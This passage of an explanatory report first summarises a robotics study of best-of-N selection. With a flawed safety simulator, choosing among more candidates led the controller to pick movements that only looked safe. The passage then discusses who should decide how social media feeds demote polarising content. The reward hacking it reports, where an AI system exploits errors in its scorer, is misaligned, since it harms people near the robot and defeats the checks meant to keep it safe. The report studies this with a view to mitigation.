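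*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, the November 2026 robotics paper mentioned earlier, reports a test of this problem with simulated robots. A control model proposed several short movements, and a simulator predicted the result of each. The system then scored the movements, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task, and the robot carried out the one with the highest total. The 60 tasks included handing over a can without touching a person's hand. To imitate an imperfect safety score, the researchers added errors to the simulator, such as misjudging objects' positions by about ten centimetres.

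| Simulator used for scoring | Candidates | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Even the flawed scores helped a little on average, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. Some tasks went worse with more candidates. When the robot had to put down a banana, it broke a safety rule in four of ten attempts with five candidates and in eight of ten with fifty. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, so these examples show what can happen but not how often.

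The weighted sum could choose an unsafe movement even when the simulator predicted the danger, if progress on the task outweighed it. A filter that accepts only movements with no predicted danger would prevent this. The weighted sum could also choose an unsafe movement when the simulator missed the danger, and the filter would accept that movement too.

Missed dangers became more common as the number of candidates grew, rising from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. For misjudged positions, the researchers applied the filter to the same saved decisions and counted 95 missed dangers with five candidates and 161 with 75. Part of that last rise may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count left out because no candidate passed. With fifty candidates, at least one always passed. Adding candidates therefore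 solves the problem of none passing the filter, but it also gives the system more chances to find a movement that only looks safe.

The researchers fitted new weights to maximise the true combined score, but this did not reliably help. For misjudged positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the safety predictions were too noisy. Safe completions then rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but broken safety rules also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. The new weights helped slightly with one of the other two errors and made results worse with the other.

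Pessimistic selection could limit how much an unusually high safety score affects the choice. An operator also needs to check the chosen outputs with a test that wasn't used to select them, since they have all already passed the filter.

### Who chooses the properties

Even with a perfect classifier, someone would have to decide which properties should count. Some people will object that a company or a group of researchers shouldn't decide what is good for adults to read. The small drop in users' experience in the six-month experiment gives this objection some support. People might accept a slightly less pleasant feed if it made their country less divided, but the participants had agreed to take part in research, and a platform's ordinary users would not have.

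One reply is that a feed ranked by engagement also reflects somebody's decision about what people see. Demoting a post interferes less than deleting it. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) stresses that the X experiment removed no posts, and that the same tool could let users control their own ranking. In *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025), the lead researcher points to many options between ranking by engagement and ranking by time. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a system that would let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose or create such feeds.

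Choice only partly answers the objection. Few people change their settings, so whoever sets the default still decides for most people. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Political bias is harder to rule out. One of the eight attitudes in the X experiment was the biased evaluation of politicised facts, and people on opposite sides disagree about which evaluations are biased. Piccardi and colleagues reply that the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, but a classifier could affect readers in both parties alike and still demote more posts from one side. A platform could publish how many posts it demotes from each side, although unequal numbers wouldn't prove bias if one side wrote more hostile posts. Bridging avoids some of the problem by favouring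 posts that both groups approve of, but it disadvantages minority opinions.

Companies may also refuse because of the cost. Gayo Avello thinks the link between hostile content and engagement gives platforms a strong incentive not to reduce polarisation. But people who have worked at or studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies already look beyond engagement, because a platform needs healthy connections between its users to last. The evidence suggests the loss of engagement depends on the change. Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and YouTube's loss reversed within three months, but the new rankings reduced time on Facebook and Reddit throughout a six-month experiment. A company that earns money from each minute of attention may reject even a loss of 22 seconds a day unless a law, its advertisers or its users give it a reason to accept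 it.
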